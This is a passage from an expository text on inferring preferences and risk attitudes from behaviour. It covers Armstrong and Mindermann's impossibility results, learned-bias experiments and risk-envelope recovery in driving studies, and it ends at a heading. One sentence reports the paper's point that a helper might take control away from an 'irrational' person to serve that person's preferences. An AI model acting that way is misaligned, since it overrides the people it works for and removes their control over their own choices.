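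Prices can help distinguish attitudes that lead to the same choices, because a price marks a point of indifference. A saver who fears that income will fall short of the forecast saves more, but so does a patient saver with no such fear, so savings records may not be enough to tell them apart. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* reproduces an observational equivalence of this kind, then uses asset prices to identify the fear. In that model, a small pessimistic shift in expected outcomes raises the market price of risk, the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk, almost one for one.

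When two models fit the data equally well, it is reasonable to use the more convenient one to predict behaviour under the same conditions. To predict behaviour when the odds change, it is safer to keep both. For example, the CVaR and worst-case agents fit the original records equally well, but at a 30% chance one would pay three times as much as the other to avoid the gamble.

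## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a planner from its reward

With the right gambles, an observer could tell apart most of the agents compared so far, because the list of candidates was short and every agent on it was trying to keep its costs down. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without such a list. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains everything about how the agent pursues its reward, including its biases, mistakes and attitude to risk.

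An agent with planner $p$ and reward $R$ follows the policy $p(R)$. The observer knows the environment and the agent's policy $\pi$ perfectly, and has to infer the planner and the reward from them. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the policy if $p(R)=\pi$. For the commuter who dreads bad days, one compatible pair is the planner "minimise CVaR at 0.2" with minus the travel time as the reward.

### Every reward fits

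Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function $R$ is compatible with every policy $\pi$, given a suitable planner $p$. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$, so $p(R)=\pi$ for every $R$. The theorem restricts planners only slightly more than rewards, since any planner that produces $\pi$ for some reward remains a candidate.

This ambiguity is much larger than the one from reward shaping, which leaves one free number per state when the observer knows the planner. Watching the agent in another environment can largely remove the shaping ambiguity. Rawat and Rust report a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determine the reward up to a constant. A second environment doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores its reward can prescribe any behaviour there too.

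Nor can an observer escape by using probabilities. To work out how likely the policy is under a given reward, the observer has to average over planners:

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p).$$

The term $P(p)$ is a judgement about which planners are plausible, and the observer needs it before the behaviour can be evidence for or against any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be.

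### The cost of acting on a guess

Suppose a helper has to act on the agent's behalf without knowing $R$. The helper's regret is the return it could have earned by following the best policy for $R$, minus the return it did earn. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on this regret from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied a learner whose reward signal may misreport the true reward in any way at all. Behaviour from an unknown planner is a similarly unreliable report. For any policy $\sigma$ that the helper might follow,

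$$\max_{R}\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\sigma',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma',R).$$

Whatever policy the helper follows, it is at least half as bad under some reward as the worst policy it could have followed under any reward.

The proof pairs each reward with its negative. It uses the reward $R$ with the widest gap between the best achievable return, $M$, and the worst, $m$. If the helper's policy earns $V$ under $R$, its regret is $M-V$. Under $-R$ every return changes sign, so the best achievable return is $-m$, the helper earns $-V$, and its regret is $V-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them is at least half of $M-m$.

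Suppose one road is worth 1 and another −1, and a helper doesn't know which is which. Always taking the same road has a worst-case regret of 2. Tossing a coin lowers the worst-case expected regret to 1, and no policy does better. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) derives a similar result for proportional regret. If the set of possible rewards is rich enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value for some reward in the set.

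The bound concerns the worst case over all rewards, including ones that nobody would attribute to a person. It is also the least original part of the paper. One reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), which published its peer reviews alongside the paper, thought this theorem added little to the one by Everitt and colleagues and advised the authors to emphasise their results on simplicity instead.

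### Three pairs that explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann build three compatible pairs directly from the policy, and call them degenerate.

The indifferent planner $p_\pi$ from the proof returns $\pi$ whatever its input. It goes with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy planner $p_g$ always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It goes with the reward $R_\pi$, which is 1 for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for any other.

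The last pair negates both the planner and the reward of the greedy pair. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that treats a reward the way $p$ would treat its negative, so $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)$, so negating both leaves the behaviour unchanged. The resulting agent always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward is −1 for the action it takes and 0 for every other action.

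The table applies these pairs, and the more sensible pair, to the commuter. The last column assumes that a helper maximises the expected value of the inferred reward.

| Planner and reward | Description of the commuter | What the helper would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent, zero reward | Takes the back road and wants nothing | Anything |
| Greedy, 1 for the back road | Wants to take the back road for its own sake | Take the back road |
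| Anti-greedy, −1 for the back road | Hates the back road and always does what it hates most | Take the motorway |
| CVaR at 0.2, minus travel time | Wants short journeys and dreads bad days | Take the motorway |

No one, including the commuter, ever makes a mistake under the greedy account, whereas everything anyone does is a mistake under the anti-greedy account.

### Simplicity as a way out

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data, does not rule out the degenerate pairs. They measure the complexity of a planner $p$ and reward $R$ by the pair's Kolmogorov complexity $K(p,R)$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

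Take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. A program that outputs this pair needs only a few more instructions to apply the planner to the reward, which gives $\pi$, then build the planner that always returns $\pi$ and attach a reward of zero. So

$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K(p,R)+c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra instructions. The greedy pair needs a line that checks whether an action matches $\pi$ and a search for the highest immediate reward, and its reversal needs two minus signs as well. No compatible pair, sensible or otherwise, can therefore be more than $c$ bits simpler than the degenerate ones.

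The proof depends on the programming language. A contrived language could encode the sensible pair as the single symbol 0 and make every other pair enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can express the extra steps briefly, that is, if $c$ is small. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, although there is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language.

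Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not penalise the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy. The greedy pair is slower because it runs the policy once for every available action, but this disadvantage disappears if the planner is allowed to read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a hybrid that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

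Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible pair $(p,R)$ from its reversal $(-p,-R)$, because their complexities differ by at most $c$ bits. "Take the road with the shortest average travel time" fully describes what the risk-neutral time-saver does, but not whether this commuter dislikes travel time or likes it and perversely avoids it. The two accounts differ only in whether travel time is labelled bad or good, and which label is shorter to write depends on the language.

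### What is proved and what is only argued

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest and that a sensible pair is close in complexity to its reversal. In the final version of their paper, they only conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones.

The conjecture matters because a simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. If the sensible pair were the simplest of all and $c$ were 20 bits, it could be up to about a million times as probable as a degenerate pair. But if the sensible pair is a thousand bits longer than the degenerate ones, the prior gives it almost no probability. The proved results are consistent with both cases.

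Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to believe the conjecture. A sensible pair has to imply correctly how far each of a person's choices falls short of the best one. For example, in an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between cultures and within them, and some change their minds when they hear an argument or when the questions are reordered. Finally, thousands of years of study have not produced a simple method for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour.

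The first of these reasons is incomplete, because human behaviour is also complicated, and a complicated planner-reward pair could still be the shortest way to generate it. To support the conjecture, this reason also needs the claim that the errors can't be computed easily from the policy. The long failure to find a method is weak evidence, since physics is also unfinished and few people conclude that simplicity is useless there. Inconsistent judgements seem the best of the three reasons. If people who see the same behaviour disagree about which parts are mistakes, the behaviour probably doesn't contain the answer. But if they disagree about only a few cases, a few extra bits of information would settle them.

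A conference reviewer noticed the weakness in an earlier draft, which treated the complexity of the sensible pair as a formal assumption. The reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified and pointed out that the constant could be large, but found the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's score. Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour with no experiment involving people.

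Physicists seem able to separate the universe's laws from its initial conditions, even though that split also has degenerate versions, such as an empty starting state with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. One might therefore worry that the argument against separating a planner from its reward is too strong. But one reason physicists can do this is that they can set up many different initial conditions and check that the same laws apply. Nobody can set a person's reward in the same way. Experimenters come close when they pay people for their choices, but they then have to assume that people want the money.

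Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair remains. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong considers general relativity and a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but this is harmless in physics because either theory can be used to make predictions. The same ambiguity is harmful for preferences, because someone who acts on $-R$ instead of $R$ does the opposite of what the person wants.

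The simplest account of a person may not contain a reward at all. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses Occam's razor to argue this. According to this theory, people complete patterns learned from their social surroundings, and their preferences result from that process rather than causing it. A reward-based theory needs both a mechanism that maximises utility and a utility function for every context, which the paper considers the more complex set of assumptions. If it is right, a search for the simplest explanation would lead to one that gives a helper nothing to maximise.

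### The cautious agent in reverse

The reversal applies directly to robust agents. Changing the sign of the reward changes the sign of every return, so for an agent with uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$,

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}E^{\pi}_{P}[G_{R}]\;=\;\arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}E^{\pi}_{P}[G_{-R}].$$

The right-hand side describes an agent who has the opposite reward, assumes the most favourable odds, and picks the policy that does worst under that assumption.

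A commuter who distrusts the odds of a jam puts the expected time on the motorway between 33 and 42 minutes, compared with 40 on the back road. If this commuter dislikes travelling and plans for the worst case, the motorway counts as 42 minutes, so they choose the back road. If they love travelling, 42 minutes is the motorway's best case, and they would still choose the back road if they judged each road by its best case and tried to minimise their enjoyment. The uncertainty set is the same in both cases, so an observer could recover it exactly and still get the sign of the reward wrong. The observer would call the same person a pessimist or an optimist depending on that sign. The same is true of CVaR and every other coherent risk measure, because each is a worst case over its risk envelope.

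### What fixing the planner achieves

Methods for inferring risk attitudes avoid these problems by assuming a family of planners in advance, such as agents who minimise the CVaR of their costs at some unknown level $\alpha$. No member of this family ignores its reward or aims for the worst outcome, and in problems with many steps its members look further ahead than the greedy planner. The assumption therefore rules out the three degenerate pairs and the reversal of the sensible pair.

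One of the degenerate rewards remains a problem, however. An agent that earns 1 for each action in $\pi$ and 0 for any other is guaranteed the highest possible return if it follows $\pi$, so $\pi$ is the best policy for this reward at every $\alpha$ and for every uncertainty set. The reward $\lambda\log\pi$ causes a similar problem for softmax agents because it makes the value of every state zero. All the risk measures discussed so far assign zero to a guaranteed return of zero, so if the agent scores risk step by step, this reward reproduces its choice probabilities under any of them. An observer who wants to learn anything about the agent's attitude to uncertainty must therefore restrict the reward as well, for instance by taking the costs as known or by building them from a few features such as speed and distance.

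Neither restriction comes from the behaviour. A family of reversed planners, paired with rewards of the opposite sign, would fit every data set equally well. We reject that family because we already believe that people mostly try to get what they want. That is a good reason, but we could not have learned it from travel records.

It is harder to decide whether an attitude to risk belongs in the planner or in the reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, the planner holds everything that separates the agent from a perfect maximiser of $R$, so a helper who puts the CVaR commuter's dread of jams in the planner will treat it as an error to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this can lead to a robot taking control away from an irrational person, because doing so would best serve that person's preferences. Anyone who fits a model of risk aversion to help people, and not only to predict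 their behaviour, has to decide where the attitude belongs.

### Learning the planner from examples

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term normative assumptions for beliefs about rewards or planners that can't be learned from observation. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorems apply to human observers too, people must share some of these assumptions. The practical question is how few assumptions an inference method needs.

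Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data, representing it with a neural network built to imitate planning. They simulated twelve demonstrators moving around small grids with rewards on seven squares. One demonstrator was optimal, two discounted the future inconsistently, one was short-sighted, and two over- or underestimated how reliably their moves would work. The other six were noisy versions of these.

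They tested two assumptions, each combined with a third, that a demonstrator plans the same way in all similar tasks. In the first version, the observer knows the true reward in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, learns the planner from those, and then infers the rewards in the rest. In the second, the observer knows no rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Here a network first learns to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts its planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

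The first column of figures gives the reward earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum, averaged over the twelve demonstrators. The second shows how often the fitted model predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls in the grid moved.

| Treatment of the planner | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
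| Assumed softmax | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned with the rewards, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned with the rewards, no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without a normative assumption, the network found a planner and rewards that predicted behaviour in a changed environment better than any of the others, but the rewards were almost worthless. Its predictions were also the best for the other five demonstrators without noise. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that a method has found the right reward.

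Both successful methods depend on assumptions that the theorem shows are necessary. Rewards count as "known" because someone has decided what the demonstrator wanted in those tasks. Even then, a planner could memorise the known tasks and behave arbitrarily in new ones, so Shah and colleagues also push the planner towards simplicity. Simplicity can therefore help once some normative information is available, but it can't replace that information.

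The authors were lukewarm about the results because the network is an imprecise planner. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planning calculation earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their figures support that for demonstrators without noise, where the exact calculation did best every time despite ignoring the biases. But it earned less than 10% for two of the noisy demonstrators and averaged 71.9% over all twelve, well below both learned planners. The study also didn't test real people, whose biases may change from task to task.

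More recent work also relies on assumptions about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is still learning what to do. If the observer assumes only that the demonstrator's regret becomes negligible over time, the demonstrator's behaviour generally reveals only the preferred action in each state. Assuming softmax choice gives guarantees on how close the inferred reward is to the true one.

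A planner's bias can make its reward easier to infer if the observer knows the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards of different sizes lie near a hole. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the observer learns nothing about them from its behaviour. An optimistic agent risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can infer which one is larger.

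### Objections and other kinds of evidence

Vanessa Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a research programme from 2023, she grants that any policy is optimal for a reward that favours following it, but maintains that behaviour can still be enough to ascribe a utility function. The evidence that people are irrational does not persuade her, because people who learn that they are making a mistake tend to stop. She argues that irrationality is better understood as noise or as the result of limited information and computing power. If so, far fewer planners are plausible than the theorem allows. However, a person's reaction to learning about a bias is more behaviour, and the indifferent planner reproduces that too. Her observation is a good reason to prefer one kind of planner, but it serves as a normative assumption.

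Experiments on the agent face the same limit. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from how well they seem to work. Suppose one option succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%, but the user fails to notice half of all successes. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased one whose options succeed 40% and 20% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can never update the relative odds of the two explanations.

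Biechy and colleagues then let the observer interfere by making one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on that option, but a user with confirmation bias who already strongly believes in it explains the failures away and keeps choosing it, so the observer can identify the bias with a long enough run of failures. The test doesn't work on the user who misses half of all successes, because that user sees the forced failures just as an unbiased one does. It works for confirmation bias because the observer is choosing between two specified kinds of user. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, including under manipulation or coercion, so an experiment could add no information.

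The difficulty extends to beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world. It works out which actions remain possible in a new situation given all the models the observer can't rule out, rather than trying to pick out the right one. This is sensible when the goal is prediction, but a helper also needs to know which of those actions would be good for the agent.

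In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that we may attribute preferences to someone either to predict their behaviour or to satisfy their preferences, and that the best attribution for one purpose need not be the best for the other. This is why he proposes, in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, looking for the components of preferences inside the brain.

A poker game in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix shows what evidence about an agent's internal procedure could add. Alice has a very strong hand that only four tens could beat, but Bob is betting as if he has them. She calls. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him. These two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet her call is consistent with both. We could tell them apart by reading the procedure she follows. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when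 the chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when it is *below* one half, she wants to flatter Bob.

We can read the procedure this way only if we know that the quantity it computes is her chance of winning. In a program, we may learn this from the variable's name, if we trust the programmer. Signals in a brain have no names, so someone would have to work out what each one stands for, and that again takes assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are.

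## Recovering the set of probabilities an agent guards against

Assuming that a demonstrator minimises a coherent risk measure rules out the degenerate planners but leaves a very large family of candidates. CVaR requires the observer to estimate only one number, but coherent measures in general require a whole risk envelope, which can be any convex set of probability distributions. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, showed how to estimate this envelope from observed actions, and Singh and colleagues extended the method. The observer starts with every possible distribution and uses each action to discard those that the demonstrator can't be guarding against.

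### What one action rules out

Suppose the demonstrator is in a situation $x$ and picks an action $u$, such as how hard to brake. One of several events then happens, and event $j$ costs $g_j(x,u)$. For now the observer knows these costs. A demonstrator with risk envelope $\mathcal{B}$ solves

$$\min_{u}\;\max_{q\in\mathcal{B}}\;\sum_j q_j\,g_j(x,u).$$

The method needs actions that vary continuously, because it relies on slopes. Braking slightly harder raises the cost of some events and lowers the cost of others. At the best action $u^*$ these effects cancel out under some distribution $\bar q$ in the envelope, and $\bar q$ also gives the worst-case expected cost. The observer doesn't know $\bar q$ but can work out which distributions would make the effects cancel, and then look for the one with the highest expected cost:

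$$\tau'=\max_{v}\;\sum_j v_j\,g_j(x,u^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j v_j\,\nabla_u g_j(x,u^*)=0,\;\;v\ge 0,\;\;\sum_j v_j=1.$$

This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. If the action is at its limit, for example because the brake pedal is already on the floor, the effects need not cancel. The equation then becomes an inequality, which requires only that pressing harder would not have made things worse.

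Since $\bar q$ is one of the distributions in this search, the demonstrator's worst-case expected cost is at most $\tau'$. No distribution in the envelope can exceed the worst case, so every $q$ in $\mathcal{B}$ satisfies

$$\sum_j q_j\,g_j(x,u^*)\le\tau'.$$

The distributions that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, and the observer discards the rest.

Suppose the commuter now always uses the motorway, which takes 30 minutes when clear and 90 when jammed, and must decide how much time to allow. The cost is the square of the gap between the time allowed and the time taken. Someone who puts the chance of a jam at $q$ and cares only about the average should allow $30+60q$ minutes, which is 36 minutes at the true 10%. This commuter allows 48, which is the best choice only if $q=0.3$. The expected cost is then $0.7\times 18^2+0.3\times 42^2=756$, so the inequality is $324(1-q)+1764q\le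 756$, or $q\le 0.3$. This one decision shows that the commuter doesn't guard against any chance of a jam above 30%.

When more events are possible, a single action reveals less. Suppose the motorway can also be slow and take 50 minutes. Any odds with an average journey of 48 minutes now explain the decision. The linear program picks the odds with the highest expected cost, a 30% chance of a jam and no slow days, so $\tau'$ is still 756. But the commuter might believe that 45% of days are clear, 37.5% slow and 17.5% jammed, which gives an expected cost of 456. In that case, the inequality keeps many odds that the commuter never considers.

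The observer repeats the calculation for every demonstration and keeps only the distributions that pass every test. It can limit later searches to the remaining distributions, which lets those searches rule out more. As long as the observer knows the correct costs and the demonstrator always acts optimally, the remaining set contains the true envelope.

That condition is strict because the observer can never restore a distribution after discarding it. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that if a demonstrator changed from risk-averse to risk-neutral partway through, the method would still classify them as risk-averse. For the commuter, the mistake would go the other way. If the commuter carelessly allowed 36 minutes on a single morning, the range would shrink to between 0 and 10%, and no number of 48-minute mornings would widen it again.

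### Correct predictions from the wrong envelope

Singh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the remaining set eventually predicts the demonstrator's actions perfectly. The observer must see infinitely many optimal actions, in situations that come arbitrarily close to every situation in some region. The cost of each event must vary continuously with the situation, be strictly convex in the action, and grow without limit as actions become more extreme. Because a strictly convex function curves upwards everywhere, two actions can never tie for best.

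The first step of the proof is to show that after each cut, the remaining set reproduces the action that led to the cut. The distribution $v$ found by the linear program is still in the set after the cut, and the observed action's worst-case cost over that set is exactly $\tau'$. Because the costs are convex, the observed action is the best one under $v$, so every other action costs at least $\tau'$ under $v$ and therefore at least $\tau'$ in its worst case. The observed action is thus optimal for the remaining set, and strict convexity makes it the only optimal action. The result extends by continuity to nearby situations, and the demonstrations come close to every situation in the region. Whether the result holds for non-convex costs is an open problem.

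The theorem guarantees correct predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining set is the true envelope. Three commuters would all allow 48 minutes:

- one who knows the odds and applies CVaR at one third, with an envelope from 0 to 30%
- one who thinks that the chance of a jam is between 20% and 30%, and plans for the worst
- one who cares only about the average and wrongly believes that the chance is 30%.

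The observer keeps the range from 0 to 30% for all three, however many mornings the records cover, because a jam is always the worse outcome and only the top of the range affects the decision. Suppose a jam would also excuse the commuter from a dreaded meeting, which adds a cost of 4,000 to a clear road. The clear road is now the worse outcome, so the bottom of the range matters, and the three commuters would allow 30, 42 and 48 minutes. If the region in the theorem does not include such a situation, predictions that are perfect within the region can be wrong outside it.

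Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, write that identifying coherent risk measures in IRL "largely remains unresolved". They treat one-step decisions with a known, strictly convex cost as a case settled by Singh and colleagues. That seems to overstate the result, since the commuter example meets both conditions and still does not determine the envelope. Their own method relies on a finite list of candidates and on environments that the observer designs.

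The method did better in simulations than the theorem guarantees. Singh and colleagues generated random systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs, ten state variables, five controls and three possible events. After about 20 observed actions, the remaining set closely matched the true envelope, and errors in predicting new actions were already small after about ten. Random systems are a favourable test because each event is likely to be the costliest in some situations, so the observed actions cut the set from many directions. The test was also favourable because the simulated demonstrator never made a mistake.

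### When the cost is unknown too

If the observer doesn't know the cost, Singh and colleagues build it from features such as distance and relative speed, each with an unknown weight $c_h$. They can assume that the weights are non-negative and sum to one, because multiplying all costs by a constant doesn't change the choices of an agent with a coherent risk measure.

The expected cost now contains products of two unknowns, a probability $v_j$ and a weight $c_h$, so the search for the costliest distribution is no longer a linear program. Singh and colleagues treat each product as a single unknown, $z_{jh}=v_jc_h$, which makes the program linear in $z$. Each observed action then gives a half-space of possible products, and the observer can predict actions directly from the remaining set of products.

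Separating the weights from the probabilities is useful if the agent is likely to face different costs with the same attitude to risk, or the reverse. Suppose the commuter minds lateness and waiting, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and guards against a 20% chance of a jam. The products are:

| | Lateness | Waiting | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear road | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Jam | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
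| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

The row totals are the probabilities and the column totals are the weights. However, the linear program could also return 0.50 and 0.30 in the first row and 0.20 and 0 in the second. These numbers have the same totals but describe someone who minds waiting on clear days and not at all in a jam, which no single pair of weights can produce. In a table of products, every row is a multiple of the same row, so the matrix has rank one. A linear program can't enforce this condition because the set of rank-one matrices is not convex. The average of two of them usually has a higher rank. Singh and colleagues leave out the rank condition, which makes the split between cost and attitude only approximate.

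They suggest checking that the corners of the remaining set give similar estimates of the weights and that each corner is close to a rank-one matrix. In a simulation with three cost features and 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered around the true ones and the estimated envelope was close to the true envelope. Passing both checks shows that one cost and one envelope can explain the data, but a demonstrator who has the odds wrong and isn't guarding against anything could also pass.

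### Looking more than one event ahead

In tasks such as driving, people prepare for an event, see what happens and react. Majumdar and colleagues use this pattern to separate a driver's costs from their attitude to risk. Once the car ahead has braked, the driver behind faces no more uncertainty until the next event, so their reaction depends on their costs but not on their attitude to risk. Ordinary IRL can therefore estimate the cost weights from the reactions. Majumdar and colleagues then use these weights to calculate how the driver would have reacted to the events that did not happen, which they need to obtain a half-space from the driver's preparations. The method assumes that drivers look only one event ahead.

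If drivers look further ahead, they react to each event while also preparing for the next. The observer would have to infer a whole tree of plans that the driver never carried out, and the optimality conditions would no longer be linear. Singh and colleagues therefore replace the half-space method with a statistical fit for these problems. They fix the directions of the envelope's faces in advance and estimate only how far in each face lies. They also limit the driver to a short list of typical manoeuvres and assume a softmax rule, under which manoeuvres with lower risk scores are more likely. They compute the scores with a Bellman equation that applies the risk measure at each stage, then choose the face positions and cost weights that make the observed manoeuvres most probable.

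The statistical version tolerates mistakes, since an odd action lowers the probability of an envelope but doesn't permanently exclude anything. But Singh and colleagues lose the convergence theorem and the guarantee that the estimate contains the true envelope. They also can no longer use reactions alone to estimate costs, because each manoeuvre on the menu now covers both preparation and reaction. The fitting problem is not convex, so the search can stop at a local optimum.

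### The driving studies

Majumdar and colleagues tested the half-space version on ten people who used a joystick to follow a car as closely as they could without passing it. The leading car switched at random to one of five speed settings every two seconds, and a bar on the screen counted down to the next change. The most cautious participant dropped back just before each change and closed the gap afterwards. After training on one minute of driving, the risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten participants. For the most cautious participant, its average error was 6.7, compared with 9.1 for the risk-neutral model.

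For participant 9, however, the error rose from 5.6 to 11.6, which almost cancelled the gains for everyone else. Averaged over all ten participants, the error was 5.9 for the risk-sensitive model and 6.0 for the neutral one. The estimated envelope for participant 9 covered almost every possible set of odds, and the paper suggests that the model may have needed more data. A general weakness of the method is that when the observed actions rule out very little, it infers an agent who guards against everything, so a lack of evidence looks like extreme caution.

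The later study by Singh and colleagues used a realistic driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car performed one of four manoeuvres at random: carrying on as before (30%), accelerating (30%), braking (30%) or changing lanes (10%). The ten participants knew the possible manoeuvres and their timing but not the probabilities. After about a minute of practice, each participant drove for one minute to provide training data and another to test the predictions.

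The statistical model assumed that drivers look two events ahead. It had six cost features, including distance, relative speed, jerky acceleration and leaving the road. The envelope had eight faces, which set an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each manoeuvre. The neutral model had the same features, the same two-event horizon and the same kind of softmax rule, but assumed that drivers minimise expected cost under the true probabilities. The table gives the percentage by which the risk-sensitive model reduced the prediction error for each participant.

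| Participant | Distance to the leader | Relative speed | Sideways position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 |

Participant 2 was highly risk-averse and stayed about six car lengths behind the leader on average. Participant 4, whom the model classed as risk-neutral, stayed about three behind, and the two models predicted this driver's distance and speed about equally well. The risk-sensitive model was most useful in dangerous moments. When participant 2 came within four car lengths of the leader, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking with a probability of about 89%. The neutral model's prediction was much less certain, and the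 action it rated most probable would have brought the cars even closer together.

The table also gives a reason to doubt that all of the improvement comes from modelling attitudes to risk. Singh and colleagues expected little benefit for sideways position because the main danger came from the leader's braking and accelerating. They describe the two models as comparable there because the errors were small in absolute terms. But the average percentage improvement for sideways position was 11%, the same as for distance. Some of the improvement may come from the extra flexibility of eight adjustable limits.

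An observer who ignores a driver's attitude to risk can misjudge the driver's costs. For participant 5, the weight on not falling too far behind was 0.64 in the risk-sensitive model and 0.23 in the risk-neutral one, so an observer who assumed risk neutrality would conclude that this driver cared much less about keeping up. For participant 2, the two models gave similar weights, so the risk-sensitive model's better predictions came mainly from the envelope. Singh and colleagues take these two cases as evidence that adjusting the costs alone can't reproduce such behaviour. The cases do show this for the six features in the study, although a richer set of features might have done better.

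### Risk, ambiguity or a wrong idea of the odds

Both papers point out that the driving task can be read as involving either ambiguity or risk. Nobody told the participants the probabilities, which makes the task ambiguous, but they had time to learn how the leading car behaved and may have roughly known the odds by the end. Fitting an envelope cannot settle which reading is right, because neither version of the method uses the true probabilities and the odds never changed during the study.

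The neutral model also assumes that drivers know the true odds, whereas the risk-sensitive model can fit any odds, including a single mistaken belief. The risk-sensitive model would therefore fit better even if a driver cared only about the average outcome but wrongly thought that the leader braked half the time. A neutral model with fitted beliefs would have been a fairer comparison. Without one, the improvements in the table can't be attributed to risk aversion alone.

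The estimated envelopes suggest that mistaken beliefs mattered. If an agent never rates a gamble below its true average cost, its envelope must contain the true odds. Participant 2's envelope puts the probability that the leader brakes between about 50% and 85%, but the true probability was 30%. Dislike of risk alone can't explain this. Either participant 2 overestimated how often the leader braked, or the estimated envelope is wrong.

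The model's worst predictions for this driver fit either explanation. They came when the cars were five or six lengths apart, a distance at which the leader's braking helps the driver by closing the gap. The lower limit of 50% matters there, and at one point the model predicted weaker acceleration than the driver chose. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to slight overfitting and suggest collecting more training data.

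Participant 5 is harder to understand. The estimated envelope gives braking by the leader a very low probability and acceleration a wide range, and Singh and colleagues say this uncertainty about acceleration led the driver to brake pre-emptively. But a driver who fears the leader will speed away has a reason to stay close. The envelope may compensate for something the model lacks.

Majumdar and colleagues found a similar problem in the joystick game. Their most cautious participant dropped back even further than the risk-sensitive model predicted, perhaps because the participant overestimated how much the leader would slow down. An envelope can change the probabilities of the listed events but not the events themselves. Majumdar and colleagues suggest adding fictitious events to the list, such as an even lower speed, so that the model can represent exaggerated fears of this kind.

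### Starting from a reference

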